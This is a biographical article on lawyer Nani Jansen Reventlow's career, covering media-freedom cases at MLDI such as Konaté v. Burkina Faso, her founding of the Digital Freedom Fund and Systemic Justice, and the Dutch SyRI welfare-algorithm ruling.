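# Nani Jansen Reventlow: her career from media-freedom litigation to Systemic Justice

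## Legal training, first jobs and the idea of strategic litigation

Nani Jansen Reventlow is a Dutch human-rights lawyer and author. She has spent most of her career on strategic litigation, which means bringing court cases to change law, policy or practice beyond the outcome for the client. She first did this as a lawyer for journalists at the Media Legal Defence Initiative (MLDI), a London organisation now called Media Defence. She then founded two organisations that help other people go to court. The Digital Freedom Fund (DFF), in Berlin, funds and supports European digital rights cases, which concern the effects of digital technology on human rights such as privacy, free expression and equal treatment. Systemic Justice, in Amsterdam, works with communities that want to use the law against racial, social and economic injustice. She appears in older records as Yakaré-Oulé (Nani) Jansen.

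Jansen Reventlow left DFF in December 2021 and Systemic Justice on 30 June 2026. Her second departure followed a nine-month handover to Benjamin, who now heads the organisation and has described how the two shared the work (Benjamin, 2026). Many online biographies from before that date still list her as director. She did not name a next post in her farewell remarks, but her website offers her services for selected consultancy projects.

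The table lists Jansen Reventlow's main posts. Most of the dates come from her August 2023 CV, and the later changes come from her website as of June 2026.

| Dates | Organisation | Post |
|---|---|---|
| July 2007 – October 2011 | De Brauw Blackstone Westbroek (law firm), Amsterdam and New York | Associate, then senior associate |
| November 2011 – June 2016 | MLDI, London | Legal counsel, senior legal counsel, and from July 2014 legal director |
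| From June 2016 | Doughty Street Chambers (barristers' chambers), London | Associate tenant; by June 2026, member of its Academic Expert Panel |
| From September 2016 | Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, Harvard University | Fellow in 2016–2017, then affiliate (still so in August 2023) |
| March 2017 – December 2021 | DFF, Berlin | Founder and director |
| September 2018 – 2021 | Columbia Law School, New York | Lecturer in law |
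| From April 2020 | Blavatnik School of Government, Oxford University | Adjunct professor (still on her website in June 2026) |
| June 2021 – 30 June 2026 | Systemic Justice, Amsterdam | Founder and director; handover to her successor from September 2025 |

Jansen Reventlow's early career followed no set timetable, but both her directorships lasted about five years. In *Embarking on a joyful leadership transition and the next phase*, Jansen Reventlow (2025) recalled telling the DFF board at its first meeting that she would leave after five years.

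### Amsterdam, New York and the failed applications

Most of what is known about these years comes from interviews she gave a decade or more later. Her CV confirms the degrees and dates, but the reasons and turning points come from her own account. She told the Zimbabwean lawyer Angela Mudukuti that her path "looks neat on paper but it was not all by design" (Mudukuti, in *Nani Jansen Reventlow*, a profile for ATLAS, a network of women in international law).

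She began by studying for a Dutch law degree at the University of Amsterdam. In her first months there, she took an introductory course in international law and liked it enough to add a second degree in international and European law, keeping the first to be safe. She finished Dutch civil law in January 2005 and international and European law in March. Each degree carries the title *meester in de rechten*, roughly equivalent to an American J.D. or an English LL.B.

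Jansen Reventlow became more interested in human rights in New York. In *Nani Jansen Reventlow*, a December 2016 interview published by Women in Foreign Policy, she described spending half a year as an exchange student at Fordham Law School, where she took only courses in public international law, human rights and related subjects, and then interning at the Dutch mission to the United Nations. As a student she was interested in women's rights, law and development, and the law of peacekeeping operations, but not press freedom.

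She then studied for a master's degree in law (LL.M.) at Columbia University, on a scholarship programme that links Columbia with the universities of Amsterdam and Leiden. She focused on human rights, humanitarian law and development, and graduated in May 2006 with an honour that Columbia gives for high marks. By her own account, she realised halfway through the first semester that she had studied enough, and started to look for work.

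American visa rules allow foreign graduates to stay in the country for a further year of practical training. She used hers for an internship at Security Council Report, a New York non-profit that follows the work of the UN Security Council. An older account, Columbia Law School's *Nani Jansen '06 LL.M. Wins Landmark Freedom of Expression Case* (2015), describes her as a researcher on international peace and security for a New York non-profit, presumably the same job. Meanwhile, she applied for every human-rights post she could find and tracked the applications in a spreadsheet. She got quite far in some of the procedures, but nobody hired her.

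Part of the trouble was money. She had no parents who could finance her, so she had worked her way through law school and taken out student loans. The employers she applied to gave little weight to the unpaid and part-time work she had done as a student. Many of the people she asked for advice were getting their experience through unpaid internships at the UN, which she could not do with loans to repay. She told Mudukuti that, as an employer herself, she now understands the preference for applicants with some experience, but she also called unpaid internships "hugely problematic". Asking for experience is sensible, but if only unpaid work provides it, the requirement favours applicants whose families have money.

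One opening came up with the UN mission in Haiti, through the UN's volunteer programme. She discussed it with a friend in the UN's legal department, who asked whether she could be effective immediately. She was not sure, since she had never practised law. The friend advised her to get proper training at a law firm for a few years before making the switch. She took the advice "though not with great enthusiasm".

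### Four years at De Brauw Blackstone Westbroek

In July 2007 she joined De Brauw Blackstone Westbroek, a large Dutch commercial firm where she had been an intern, as a trainee. She stayed until October 2011. Trainees there spent half their time on transactions, such as company takeovers, and half on disputes. She managed to avoid most of the transactional work, since her placement for it was in the intellectual property and information technology department, which mostly handled disputes. The nearest she came to a takeover was checking the technology side of a company that a client wanted to buy. She also advised on European privacy rules, outsourcing contracts and e-commerce.

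For the second half she moved to international litigation and arbitration. Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree on one or more arbitrators and accept their award as binding. An award is of little use if the loser keeps assets in another country whose courts refuse to recognise it, and she litigated the recognition of foreign awards before the Dutch Supreme Court. She sought out as much investment treaty arbitration as she could get, in which a foreign company brings a claim against a state under a treaty promising fair treatment of foreign investors. She liked this work because it still involved some public international law.

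She has said that her aim at the firm was to get out and into human rights work, and that the preparation it gave her was a side effect. Still, some of the work listed above resembles what she did later. She returned to privacy law and technology disputes at DFF, and an investor's claim against a state is similar to a journalist's, since both bring a government before an international tribunal over its obligations under a treaty it signed.

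To stay involved in that field, she did unpaid legal work. She joined the Dutch branch of the International Commission of Jurists, an organisation that defends the rule of law, and worked on a shadow report about the Netherlands for the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN member states examine one another's human-rights records. A shadow report presents the findings of independent organisations alongside the government's own account. She also worked in the Africa working group of Lawyers for Lawyers, a Dutch foundation that supports lawyers under threat.

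She credits the firm, which insisted on thorough, near-perfect work, with making her "a halfway decent lawyer", but its culture did not suit her. In *Nani Jansen Reventlow im Porträt*, an October 2018 interview for breaking through, a German website that profiles women in law, she compared working through weekends on a human-rights case with the endless hours at a big firm, which often resulted from somebody else's bad planning.

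The firm's handling of race was a sharper reason for her discomfort. She had joined an initiative that some of the firm's senior women had started to improve the position of women there. At one meeting, she pointed out that fewer than five of the firm's lawyers were people of colour, in a firm with 350 staff. The meetings continued, but nobody invited her again. Her objection that work on gender can leave out race later became part of the method of Systemic Justice, which looks at how several grounds of disadvantage combine to affect the same person.

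Jansen Reventlow told *breaking through* that a few years at a decent firm, with human-rights cases on the side, was one good path into strategic litigation. She told Mudukuti that her own years at a firm were a detour that had served her well, but that she would not recommend it to everyone. Her career supports this advice mainly for people who want to litigate, since the firm taught her to litigate and she then moved to a job centred on it. Someone who wanted to do research or campaigning would have had less use for that training.

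In 2011 Jansen Reventlow applied for a post in strategic litigation at the Open Society Justice Initiative, a legal organisation within George Soros's foundations, but did not come close to an interview. About a month later she heard of a similar post at MLDI. The job appealed to her, but it concerned press freedom, and she knew nothing about the law of free expression. A friend at ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, told her to apply anyway because MLDI would never find a candidate who met every requirement in the advertisement. She read everything she could find on the subject, had what she remembers as an "ok" interview, and started in November 2011. She has since described her friend's advice not to disqualify yourself beforehand as some of the best she ever received.

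### What makes a case strategic

The MLDI post appealed to Jansen Reventlow more for the kind of work, strategic litigation, than for its subject, media freedom. In strategic litigation, a lawyer asks a court to settle a dispute but also seeks an effect that will outlast it, and chooses the client, court, timing and arguments accordingly.

Jansen Reventlow (2019) opened a public lecture in Amsterdam, *Digital rights are human rights. And you can defend them in court*, with a simple example. A Romanian sales engineer, Mr Bărbulescu, had installed Yahoo Messenger on his work computer because his boss wanted him to answer clients' questions with it. The employer later discovered that he had also used it for private messages, against instructions, and fired him on 1 August 2007. The dispute was about one man's job, but it also raised the question of how far an employer may read what staff write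 to other people, which affects anyone with a work computer. Bărbulescu took his complaint to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in 2017 that the Romanian courts had not properly protected his private life. The ruling also had the kind of effect a strategic litigator seeks, because it set out what national courts must check in such cases from then on, including whether the employer gave warning of the monitoring.

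Strategic litigation can have aims other than changing the law. In announcing its launch, Digital Freedom Fund (2018) stressed the reform or striking down of laws that do not serve the public. Systemic Justice's *Strategisch procederen* (2025), a Dutch guide for people considering legal action, gives a wider range of aims, including making people and institutions follow existing law, drawing attention to an issue, starting or strengthening a campaign, and confirming the truth of what people and communities have lived through. A case can achieve several of these aims at once, or achieve some but not others.

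In the 2018 interview, Jansen Reventlow said that strategic litigation takes the vision to ask "What do I want to achieve?" and then the realism to judge how much of it is within reach. She saw risk as unavoidable, but said it should be a calculated risk on a case the lawyer can actually win. She was already teaching this kind of planning by 2016, when she described training sessions in which lawyers worked through a case's possible good and bad outcomes, its wider context and their potential allies.

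The case must be winnable because an ill-conceived one, she warned, "could set back the whole field for decades". In an ordinary lawsuit the loser bears most of the loss. But when a high court rejects a broad claim about rights, governments and companies can cite the judgment against later claimants, who had no say in the choice of case and may have better facts and evidence. Bărbulescu's case nearly became an example. A smaller chamber of the European Court ruled against him in January 2016, and if he had stopped there, employers across Europe could have relied on that ruling.

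She then added, as an exception, that a loss need not be a disaster if there is a good plan for turning it into a win, and that some cases succeed outside the courtroom precisely because they are lost. She gave no example, but a judgment that the law permits something plainly unfair can move the public, and then parliament, to change the law. The exception is reasonable but easy to abuse, since almost any defeat can be described afterwards as useful publicity. Requiring a plan guards against this, because the lawyer has to know before the judgment what the campaign will do with a defeat and whether the client can live with one.

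That is a lot to ask of some clients. In the same interview, she talked about losing cases in which she had badly wanted to get someone out of prison. She said the hardest part of her work was that some cases draw public attention while others, just as serious, stay unknown. But she also told Mudukuti that, for the people she represented in international courts, being heard by a judge was a victory in itself. Her view carries some weight, though it is the lawyer's account and not the clients'.

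In her first question, "I" refers to the lawyer. In 2018 she described strategic litigation in terms of the qualities a good litigator needs, and did not say who decides what a case is for. The Asser Institute's *[New podcast] Strategic litigation* (2025) summarises a later podcast interview in which she argued that the communities an injustice affects know the solutions and should be in charge of the cases that concern them, with lawyers in support. On that view, they should also decide which risks are worth taking.

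## Defending journalists before national and regional courts

MLDI was still fairly new and had around 40 cases when Jansen Reventlow joined it as legal counsel in November 2011. She told Mudukuti that it had about 150 by the time she left. MLDI's own lawyers litigated roughly a tenth of these and supported other lawyers in the rest. She became legal director in July 2014, responsible for litigation in Africa, Asia, Europe and Latin America. Jansen Reventlow (2023) states in her CV that she represented clients or advised on cases in over 50 national jurisdictions.

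Jansen Reventlow told *breaking through* that common law was the greatest challenge at first, because she had trained in the Dutch civil-law system, but that the essentials, such as the remedies a client can seek, are similar everywhere. Since nobody can be an expert in 50 legal systems, she prepared for each new court by reading as much of its procedure and case law as she could, then talking to people who had litigated there. The courts usually expected a "Mr. Jansen", and at one international human-rights court a registry lawyer asked her client, in front of her, whether the client had known she was a woman when hiring her.

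In an early case, she argued before the Supreme Court of Rwanda for two newspaper journalists, Agnès Uwimana Nkusi and Saidati Mukakibibi. They had received prison sentences of 17 and seven years for minimising the genocide, threatening national security and defaming the president, after publishing articles critical of the government. In April 2012 the Supreme Court cut the sentences to four and three years. The two women then complained to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which examines complaints against states but cannot issue binding judgments. It had not published a decision six years later, as Jansen Reventlow and Adjolohoun noted in *Will Konaté set African journalists free?* (2018).

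She also worked with the barrister Amal Clooney on the case of Khadija Ismayilova, an investigative journalist imprisoned by Azerbaijan. Jansen Reventlow believes that publicity was crucial in that case and drew attention to other attacks on the press there. Her remark about uneven public attention also referred to this case, since most of MLDI's equally serious cases at the time stayed unknown. A judgment that changes the law can also protect journalists nobody has heard of. Her best-known case began with the editor of a small weekly in Burkina Faso.

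### Konaté v. Burkina Faso: from the newspaper to the court

Lohé Issa Konaté edited *L'Ouragan* ("the Hurricane"). In August 2012 the paper published three articles, two of which he wrote, accusing a state prosecutor, Placide Nikiéma, of corruption and abuse of power. One headline named the prosecutor, three police officers and a bank official as the masterminds of a banknote-counterfeiting racket. Nikiéma filed a complaint for defamation, public insult and contempt of court.

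On 29 October 2012 the Ouagadougou High Court sentenced Konaté to 12 months in prison, and he was jailed promptly. The court also ordered him to pay a fine of about $3,000, damages of $9,000 and costs of $500, and suspended his newspaper for six months. His lawyers said the total was 20 times Burkina Faso's annual output per person. An appeal court upheld the whole judgment on 10 May 2013.

Konaté then engaged MLDI. In June 2013 Jansen Reventlow and the London barrister John Jones QC applied on his behalf to the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights in Arusha, Tanzania. It is a regional court, which means that the states of a region set it up by treaty and it can hold a state to its obligations. Steven Finizio, of the law firm WilmerHale, joined them later. He and Jones worked without pay.

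The lawyers' main request, which went well beyond Konaté's own sentence, was for the Court to find that Burkina Faso's criminal defamation laws violated freedom of expression. These laws make damaging someone's reputation a crime and not only a ground for a civil claim. If the Court would not go that far, the lawyers asked it to find that prison sentences for defamation violated freedom of expression. Media Defence's *African Court urged* quotes her as saying, "No matter how serious the matter, defamation can be settled through the civil law."

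In a case of this kind, the applicant sues the state, and the judges decide whether it broke a treaty rather than hearing a further appeal. They first check that they have jurisdiction, then that the application meets the conditions for being heard, and then decide whether the state violated the applicant's rights. They may award compensation in a separate judgment.

Konaté easily established jurisdiction, but he could not have done so against most African states. An individual can sue a state at the African Court only if that state has made a special declaration allowing it, and only a minority had done so. Burkina Faso's declaration took effect in January 2004. The country had also ratified the treaties on which Konaté relied, and its courts confirmed his sentence after all these commitments were in force.

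In *Lohé Issa Konaté v. Burkina Faso*, Burkina Faso raised several objections before the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights. One concerned the country's name, which Konaté's lawyers had given as the "People's Democratic Republic of Burkina Faso" on the cover and two other pages of the application. The government argued that the application was not directed at it, because no such state existed, and that the name was an insult, because it recalled notorious dictatorships. The lawyers apologised for a typographical error. The judges noted that Burkina Faso had filed a response and complied with part of an earlier order in the case, so it plainly knew it was the respondent.

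A more serious objection was that Konaté had not appealed to Burkina Faso's highest criminal court, the Cour de cassation. Most human-rights treaties require applicants to use the remedies available at home first. His lawyers argued that the five-day deadline was too short, especially without the written judgment. They lost on this point because he only had to give notice within five days and could have filed his reasons later.

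They succeeded on another ground. The Cour de cassation could overturn a judgment that misapplied the law, but only the Constitutional Council could strike down the law itself, and individuals could not apply to the Council. Since Konaté was challenging the law, no domestic remedy could have given him what he wanted. The strategic aim of the case therefore helped to get it heard. If he had asked only for relief from his own sentence, the objection might well have succeeded.

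### The hearing and the judgment

Konaté was in prison during the early stages of the case. His lawyers asked the Court to order his immediate release or, failing that, adequate medical care. On 4 October 2013 the Court ordered the medical care. He left prison later that month after serving the full year. The case still mattered to him because he risked another two years in prison if he failed to pay the money he owed.

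The hearing took place on 20 and 21 March 2014. According to Jansen Reventlow's account in Media Defence's *Arguing the first free speech case at the African Court*, each side had 45 minutes to speak, and the lawyers had already filed their written arguments, their authorities and, the day before, their speaking notes. Jansen Reventlow dealt with the articles, the severity of the penalties and the consequences for journalists elsewhere in Africa. Jones set out the legal test and argued that criminal defamation failed it, and Finizio answered the objections to admissibility. A group of 18 organisations supporting free expression also had half an hour, the first time the Court had let outside interveners speak at a hearing.

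Burkina Faso used its speaking time to argue for the first time that Konaté was not a journalist, because he had no press card and had not registered his newspaper with the tax authorities. His lawyers, who had ten minutes to reply, answered that the state had prosecuted him under its press law. After the speeches, each judge could ask questions, which the parties answered the next day. The judges later agreed that Burkina Faso's courts had punished Konaté as a journalist, and added that everyone has the right to freedom of expression.

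The Court gave judgment on 5 December 2014. International law lets a state restrict free expression only if the restriction is set out in a clear law, serves a legitimate aim and is necessary and proportionate to that aim. Konaté's lawyers had argued that the defamation laws were too vague, but the judges found them clear enough and accepted that protecting reputations is a legitimate aim. They found the laws disproportionate, however, because a prosecutor is a public figure who must tolerate more criticism than a private citizen, and Burkina Faso had not shown that it needed prison sentences to protect the reputations of its judicial officers.

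All ten judges agreed that prison sentences for defamation violated the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights and two other treaties. They also found Konaté's fine, damages and costs excessive and the suspension of his newspaper unlawful. They ordered Burkina Faso to abolish prison sentences for defamation, make its other penalties proportionate and report back within two years.

The judges split six to four over whether defamation should be a crime at all. The majority held that penalties short of prison, such as fines, did not in themselves violate the treaties. The minority, Elsie Thompson, Sophia Akuffo, Bernard Ngoepe and Duncan Tambala, would have thrown out criminal defamation "of any kind". In their view, a civil claim was enough to protect a reputation, and specific offences could deal with dangers such as incitement. The lawyers had first asked for the result the minority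 supported, but won their fallback request instead.

MLDI's publicity overstated the victory. Media Defence's *Landmark Victory Paving the Way for Press Freedom* summarised the ruling as meaning that prison is never acceptable for libel and that journalists should face criminal sanctions only in extreme circumstances. The first claim is right for ordinary defamation. The Court allowed prison only in "serious and very exceptional circumstances", and its examples were incitement to international crimes, public incitement to hatred, discrimination or violence, and threats. The four minority judges observed that such speech falls under other offences. The second claim goes too far, since the majority allowed proportionate criminal fines without reserving them for extreme cases.

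MLDI also wrote that the Court had "cleared" Konaté of the charges, but the Court had ruled on the state's conduct and had not acquitted him. This mattered when the judges considered compensation in *Lohé Issa Konaté v. Burkina Faso, Judgment on Reparations* (2016). They refused to cancel the fine, damages and costs because they did not sit as a court of appeal, and instead ordered Burkina Faso to reduce them. They also ordered the state to erase his convictions from his criminal record, a step the government had already accepted.

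On 3 June 2016, in Jansen Reventlow's last month at MLDI, the Court awarded him 35,108,000 CFA francs, or about $70,000. That was roughly a fifth of his claim, which he could only partly document. For example, he could show that he had printed 5,000 copies of some issues, but not that he could sell that many every week. The award covered lost income, his family's distress, medical costs and bus fares for prison visits. The judges rejected his claim for lost equipment for lack of evidence, although Media Defence's *African Court landmark ruling on criminal libel* (2016) stated that the award covered it.

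*Konaté* was the African Court's first judgment on criminal defamation, and the first in which it examined in detail when a state may punish speech. Jansen Reventlow's biographies often call it the Court's first judgment on freedom of expression, but the Court had already ruled on that right a week after the *Konaté* hearing. It held that Burkina Faso had violated journalists' freedom of expression by failing to find and prosecute the killers of Norbert Zongo, an investigative reporter, though it gave very little reasoning for that finding.

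### Burundi and The Gambia

The African Court could apply human-rights treaties directly. In Burundi's case, MLDI had to use the East African Court of Justice, which had no explicit power over human rights. That court enforces the treaty of the East African Community, an economic and political union. Its judges had already found a way to address human-rights violations, because the treaty commits member states to democracy, the rule of law and good governance, and a state that breaks those commitments breaches the treaty. Applicants there do not have to exhaust remedies at home first.

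In July 2013 the Burundian Journalists Union asked the East African Court of Justice to condemn a new press law. MLDI's in-house lawyers led the case, but Donald Deya, a Kenyan lawyer, argued it in court, according to Media Defence's *MLDI Leads the East African Court of Justice's First Ever Freedom*. Jansen Reventlow's CV credits her with obtaining the judgment, which is therefore best read as the work of a team she directed.

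In *Burundian Journalists Union v. The Attorney General of the Republic of Burundi* (2015), the union challenged more than 40 articles of the law and won on parts of two. The East African Court of Justice rejected bans on publishing several kinds of information, including reports on the stability of the currency and on state commissions of inquiry. It also rejected a duty to reveal confidential sources in cases involving, for example, state security or public order. It upheld the accreditation of journalists and the right of reply. The judges said they could not tell whether the fines were excessive because nobody had compared them with the penalties for other offences in Burundi.

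That outcome shows a weakness of challenging a whole law in the abstract. Konaté could show how 12 months in prison and the closure of his newspaper had harmed him, whereas the union often had only the text of the law. The East African judges also held that they could not order the law's repeal and could only direct Burundi to carry out the judgment through its own legal procedures.

The Gambian case combined the two approaches by representing individual victims and challenging the law. MLDI and a team of international and Nigerian lawyers filed it in December 2015 at the court of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS). They acted for four journalists who had fled The Gambia after being arrested for their work, and for the Federation of African Journalists, which sued on behalf of the Gambian press as a whole. Jansen Reventlow was a member of the legal team, but she had left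 MLDI by the time the court ruled on 14 February 2018.

The ECOWAS judges found that The Gambia had violated the four journalists' rights and had tortured two of them, using methods including beatings and electric shocks. According to Media Defence's *ECOWAS Court delivers landmark decision in one of our strategic cases*, they also told the government to immediately repeal or amend its criminal laws on libel, sedition and false news. The ruling went further than *Konaté* on criminal libel, although its reasoning was less developed. Jansen Reventlow and Adjolohoun praised the judges' survey of international standards but found that they never methodically applied those standards to the Gambian laws.

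### What happened after the judgments

Jansen Reventlow had worked on all three cases, and her co-author, Ségnonna Horace Adjolohoun, was a principal legal officer at the African Court. They had reason to think well of the rulings, which gives their criticism some weight. They thought the four minority judges in *Konaté* had the better legal argument, and that the majority had been too quick to accept that the defamation laws were clear. They were still optimistic overall, concluding that African regional courts were building on one another's decisions and that *Konaté* had started a movement towards decriminalising defamation.

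Governments' compliance is less encouraging. Burkina Faso did best. People involved told the two authors that it had fully complied with *Konaté*, but they thought this very unlikely without a change of regime. President Blaise Compaoré, in power for 27 years, had resigned five weeks before the judgment, so the new authorities could correct their predecessors' wrong. This evidence suggests that the judgment gave a willing government something specific to do, but does not show that the Court could have made a government comply against its will.

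The Gambia had also changed governments. Its Supreme Court struck down criminal defamation on 9 May 2018, less than three months after the ECOWAS ruling, but upheld parts of the laws on sedition and false news. In the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Gambia declares criminal defamation unconstitutional, keeps some laws on sedition, false news* (2018), an official of the organisation called the decision "one step forward, two steps backwards". According to an assessment later that year, The Gambia had yet to comply with the ECOWAS judgment.

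Burundi had not complied either. The ruling came in May 2015, during a political crisis over President Pierre Nkurunziza's bid for a third term. The country's four leading private radio stations closed, most of its journalists fled, and the union could not pursue the matter. The judgment had no practical effect for journalists in Burundi in those years, but the union's president, Alexandre Niyungeko, who was in exile, still called it a victory. He expected legislators across the region to think harder before passing restrictive laws.

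*Konaté* had its clearest influence in other countries' courts. Judges cited it when they struck down criminal defamation in Kenya in 2017 and in Lesotho in 2018, and the ECOWAS judges cited it in the Gambian case. The judges may have reached the same results without it. MLDI reported in 2015 that *Konaté* had also come up in a challenge to India's criminal defamation law, but the Indian Supreme Court upheld that law the following year.

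Jansen Reventlow and Adjolohoun argued that rulings like these need follow-up cases. They pointed to a 2008 ECOWAS judgment on slavery in Niger that had led to no further cases in ten years, although slavery persisted in the region. MLDI tried to avoid this by encouraging partner organisations to bring the next case. A Ugandan group used the Burundi ruling to challenge Uganda's criminal defamation law at the East African Court. Ronald Ssembuusi, the journalist at the centre of that case, died before the judges decided it.

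In Burkina Faso, the protection that Konaté won has proved narrow, because a ban on prison sentences for defamation does little against a government that can silence reporters without a trial. The army took power in 2022, and the military government has since sent critical journalists to the front instead of prosecuting them for defamation. In March 2025 it detained Guezouma Sanogo and Boukari Ouoba, the leaders of the national journalists' association, who had criticised its restrictions on the press. They soon appeared in a video in military uniform and were freed that July. Burkina Faso also left ECOWAS in January 2025, whose treaty was one of the three on which the Court had based its ruling.

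The route that Konaté took to the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights has also become harder to use. Rwanda, Tanzania, Benin and Côte d'Ivoire withdrew the declarations that let individuals sue them there, and Tunisia announced its withdrawal in March 2025. In July 2026 the court publicly called for greater access to justice for citizens, and its president discussed the subject with ministers in Senegal.

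## The Harvard fellowship, teaching and the Digital Freedom Fund

By 2016 Jansen Reventlow had worked on press freedom for almost five years. She told Mudukuti that free expression for the media was "a niche within a niche", and she did not want to get trapped in it. A large organisation would have given her less freedom than she had at MLDI, and there were few comparable human-rights jobs elsewhere, so she decided to design her own.

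A friend suggested the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, a research centre at Harvard, and she became a fellow there for 2016–2017 with a project she had proposed. She also consulted for NGOs. With Leigh Day, a London law firm, she looked for cases to bring before tribunals such as the African Court, but in December 2016 they were still deciding which issues and partners to take on.

Her Harvard project examined how lawyers, activists, technologists and academics could work together on cases about online free speech. In the Women in Foreign Policy interview, she said that many activists never think of going to court, while many lawyers think too little about the wider context of a case. Both may also need a technologist to explain what a system does. She asked people from different professions and countries what had helped them collaborate or prevented them from doing so, and looked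 for what their answers had in common.

The result was Catalysts for Collaboration, a website of best practices and case studies for activists who want to include litigation in their campaigns. According to Jansen Reventlow's website, a 2020 update added three languages and more cases. The advice is based on practitioners' experience. Jansen Reventlow did not compare similar cases with and without collaboration, so the project cannot show how much collaboration affects the outcome.

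She also became an adviser to Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic, where students work on legal projects about technology. She said in 2016 that she could not formally supervise them because she was not an American attorney. One early project was background research for a meeting in Bogotá, where about 50 experts discussed an international protocol for investigating threats to human-rights defenders.

In June 2016 she became an associate tenant at Doughty Street Chambers, whose barristers had often worked for MLDI without pay. She kept in touch with the media and international teams through occasional calls and an email list, and they looked for cases to take on together.

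Her teaching drew on her years at MLDI. From 2018 to 2021, she taught a seminar at Columbia Law School on well-known free-expression cases and the advocate's role in them. She and a colleague had designed the seminar and pitched it to the school. Since April 2020, she has been an adjunct professor at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, where she teaches a course on free expression in the digital age. In 2020, she was also a candidate for UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, an unpaid post whose holder reports on violations worldwide, but the Human Rights Council appointed Irene Khan, a former head of Amnesty International.

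### The founding of the Digital Freedom Fund

In February 2016 the Open Society Foundations, George Soros's grant-making network, brought European digital rights groups together in Berlin. The groups wanted more strategic litigation, which led to the idea of a separate organisation to support it. Jansen Reventlow told Mudukuti that the advertisement for a director was for a job "to run a non-existent organisation", which she "foolishly applied for".

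She started work on the Digital Freedom Fund (DFF) in March 2017 with a Word document in which she worked out the name, the governance structure and a Twitter handle. That summer she began asking activists and litigators what would help them. DFF began operating in October 2017, and Legal Dialogue interviewed her soon afterwards and asked whether the fund would go to court itself. She replied that she was a litigator by background and that the fund was a way of engaging with litigation "on another level".

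*Advancing digital rights in Europe* (Jansen Reventlow, 2018) describes DFF's first strategy meeting, where 33 people listed the cases already under way, discussed new ones and talked about breaking out of the digital rights "bubble". When she left, Jansen Reventlow wrote in *A Farewell to DFF from its Founding Director* (2021) that her mandate "came from the field" and that she had considered herself its custodian. DFF began with no more than 30 organisations that described themselves as working on digital rights, mostly from central Europe and the UK, according to *Celebrating nine years of advancing digital justice* (Hassell, 2026). People outside that circle had little say in what the fund was for, a problem Jansen Reventlow soon raised herself.

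### How the fund chooses and supports cases

Private foundations fund DFF. The Open Society Foundations, the Adessium Foundation and Omidyar Network paid for its start. The Ford Foundation gave $50,000 in 2019 and another $130,000 from 2020 through its grant *General support for advancing strategic litigation on digital rights in Europe*. By the end of 2021, DFF had 11 active funders. According to DFF's *Annual Report 2021* (2022), grants made up 42% of that year's spending, and events and training 17%. The remaining spending, about two-fifths, went to operating costs, including the salaries of staff who ran some of the training.

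NGOs, individuals and litigators can apply to DFF if their case concerns digital rights in a member state of the Council of Europe, the human-rights organisation to which nearly all European countries belong. Applicants first send a short concept note. If the project is eligible, they submit a full application, which outside experts help to assess before DFF's board decides. In its 2022 call, as reposted by fundsforNGOs, DFF asked for concrete objectives, a solid legal strategy and an explanation of how the case would advance digital rights, and warned that it made few grants above €100,000.

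A DFF grant helps with the costs of a case and the advocacy around it. Applicants can also get money for research before they decide whether to sue. At first, DFF mostly funded one level of court at a time and accepted applications year-round. In 2021 it introduced two calls for applications a year and began offering support through all levels of court. The longer support suits strategic litigation better, since a lawyer who wants a precedent from a high court has to get through the lower ones first.

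A Polish case shows how long that can take. Facebook had removed the pages of SIN, a group that helps drug users reduce harm. The digital rights organisation Panoptykon used one of DFF's first grants, made in 2018, to coordinate a lawsuit over the removal. SIN won at the district court in March 2024, and Meta, Facebook's owner, appealed.

Besides providing money, DFF held litigation retreats where lawyers worked through one another's cases and planned strategy. It also helped applicants find free legal assistance and ran workshops on publicity and on technologies such as automated content moderation. In 2019 it started a series of five calls between European and American organisations, and 29 people from 15 organisations joined the first, as Williams-Quarry (2019) reported in *Exchanging knowledge across the Atlantic*.

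The Digital Freedom Fund's *Highlighting Litigation Success in the Digital Rights Community* (2025) reports that DFF approved 58 grants worth about €2.25 million from 2018 to 2021, under Jansen Reventlow's directorship. Nearly half of that money, €1.07 million, was approved in 2020, when DFF set up a special fund for cases arising from the COVID-19 pandemic. In her farewell, Jansen Reventlow counted 60 supported projects, and DFF's own totals for these years vary slightly. Grants also became harder to win, with DFF approving 42 of 61 full applications in its first three years but only 16 of 50 in 2021.

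DFF's results are harder to measure than its spending. It logged 221 outcomes by the end of 2024, of which 179 met its standard of evidence. Outcomes range from new laws to new connections between organisations. In 2020 only 12% concerned law and policy, which DFF attributed to most of its cases still being at an early stage. By the end of 2024 the share had reached 44%. Some results came without a judgment, as in 2020, when the British Home Office shelved an algorithm for sorting visa applications after two DFF-supported groups filed a claim that it discriminated by nationality.

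### The SyRI case, from grant to judgment

The Dutch government used System Risk Indication, or SyRI, to look for people likely to commit benefit or tax fraud. A 2014 law let SyRI combine 17 categories of data from different public bodies, including records on work, debts, housing, education and fines. The software compared these records with a risk model and flagged people for investigation. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, notes that the Dutch data protection authority raised concerns in 2012 and 2014.

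The government kept the risk models secret, arguing that fraudsters would otherwise change their behaviour. But AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) pointed out that many of the factors were already known. One was low water use, which can suggest that nobody lives at an address. Fraudsters seem unlikely to use more water just to avoid suspicion. Freedom of information requests by Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten, a Dutch civil-rights group, showed that the authorities had used SyRI mainly in low-income neighbourhoods.

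That group and the Public Interest Litigation Project (PILP) led a coalition of NGOs, the trade union federation FNV and two citizens that sued the state in The Hague. DFF's *The "SyRI" welfare fraud risk-scoring algorithm* confirms that it gave the coalition €60,990 for one level of court, well above the average of about €37,000 for grants of that type. Jansen Reventlow had been a member of PILP's project board in 2016, but under DFF's procedure, DFF's own board makes the final decision on grants. The money helped the coalition continue a case it had begun in early 2018, before DFF made its first grant.

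The coalition argued that the law behind SyRI violated the European Convention on Human Rights and asked the court to set it aside. Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on extreme poverty, wrote to the judges that the system appeared to discriminate against poor people and minorities. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that SyRI breached Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private life. As DutchNews.nl (2020) reported, the judges criticised the system's secrecy, which made it hard to check, and said that combining so much data could lead to discrimination. The government stopped using SyRI and did not appeal.

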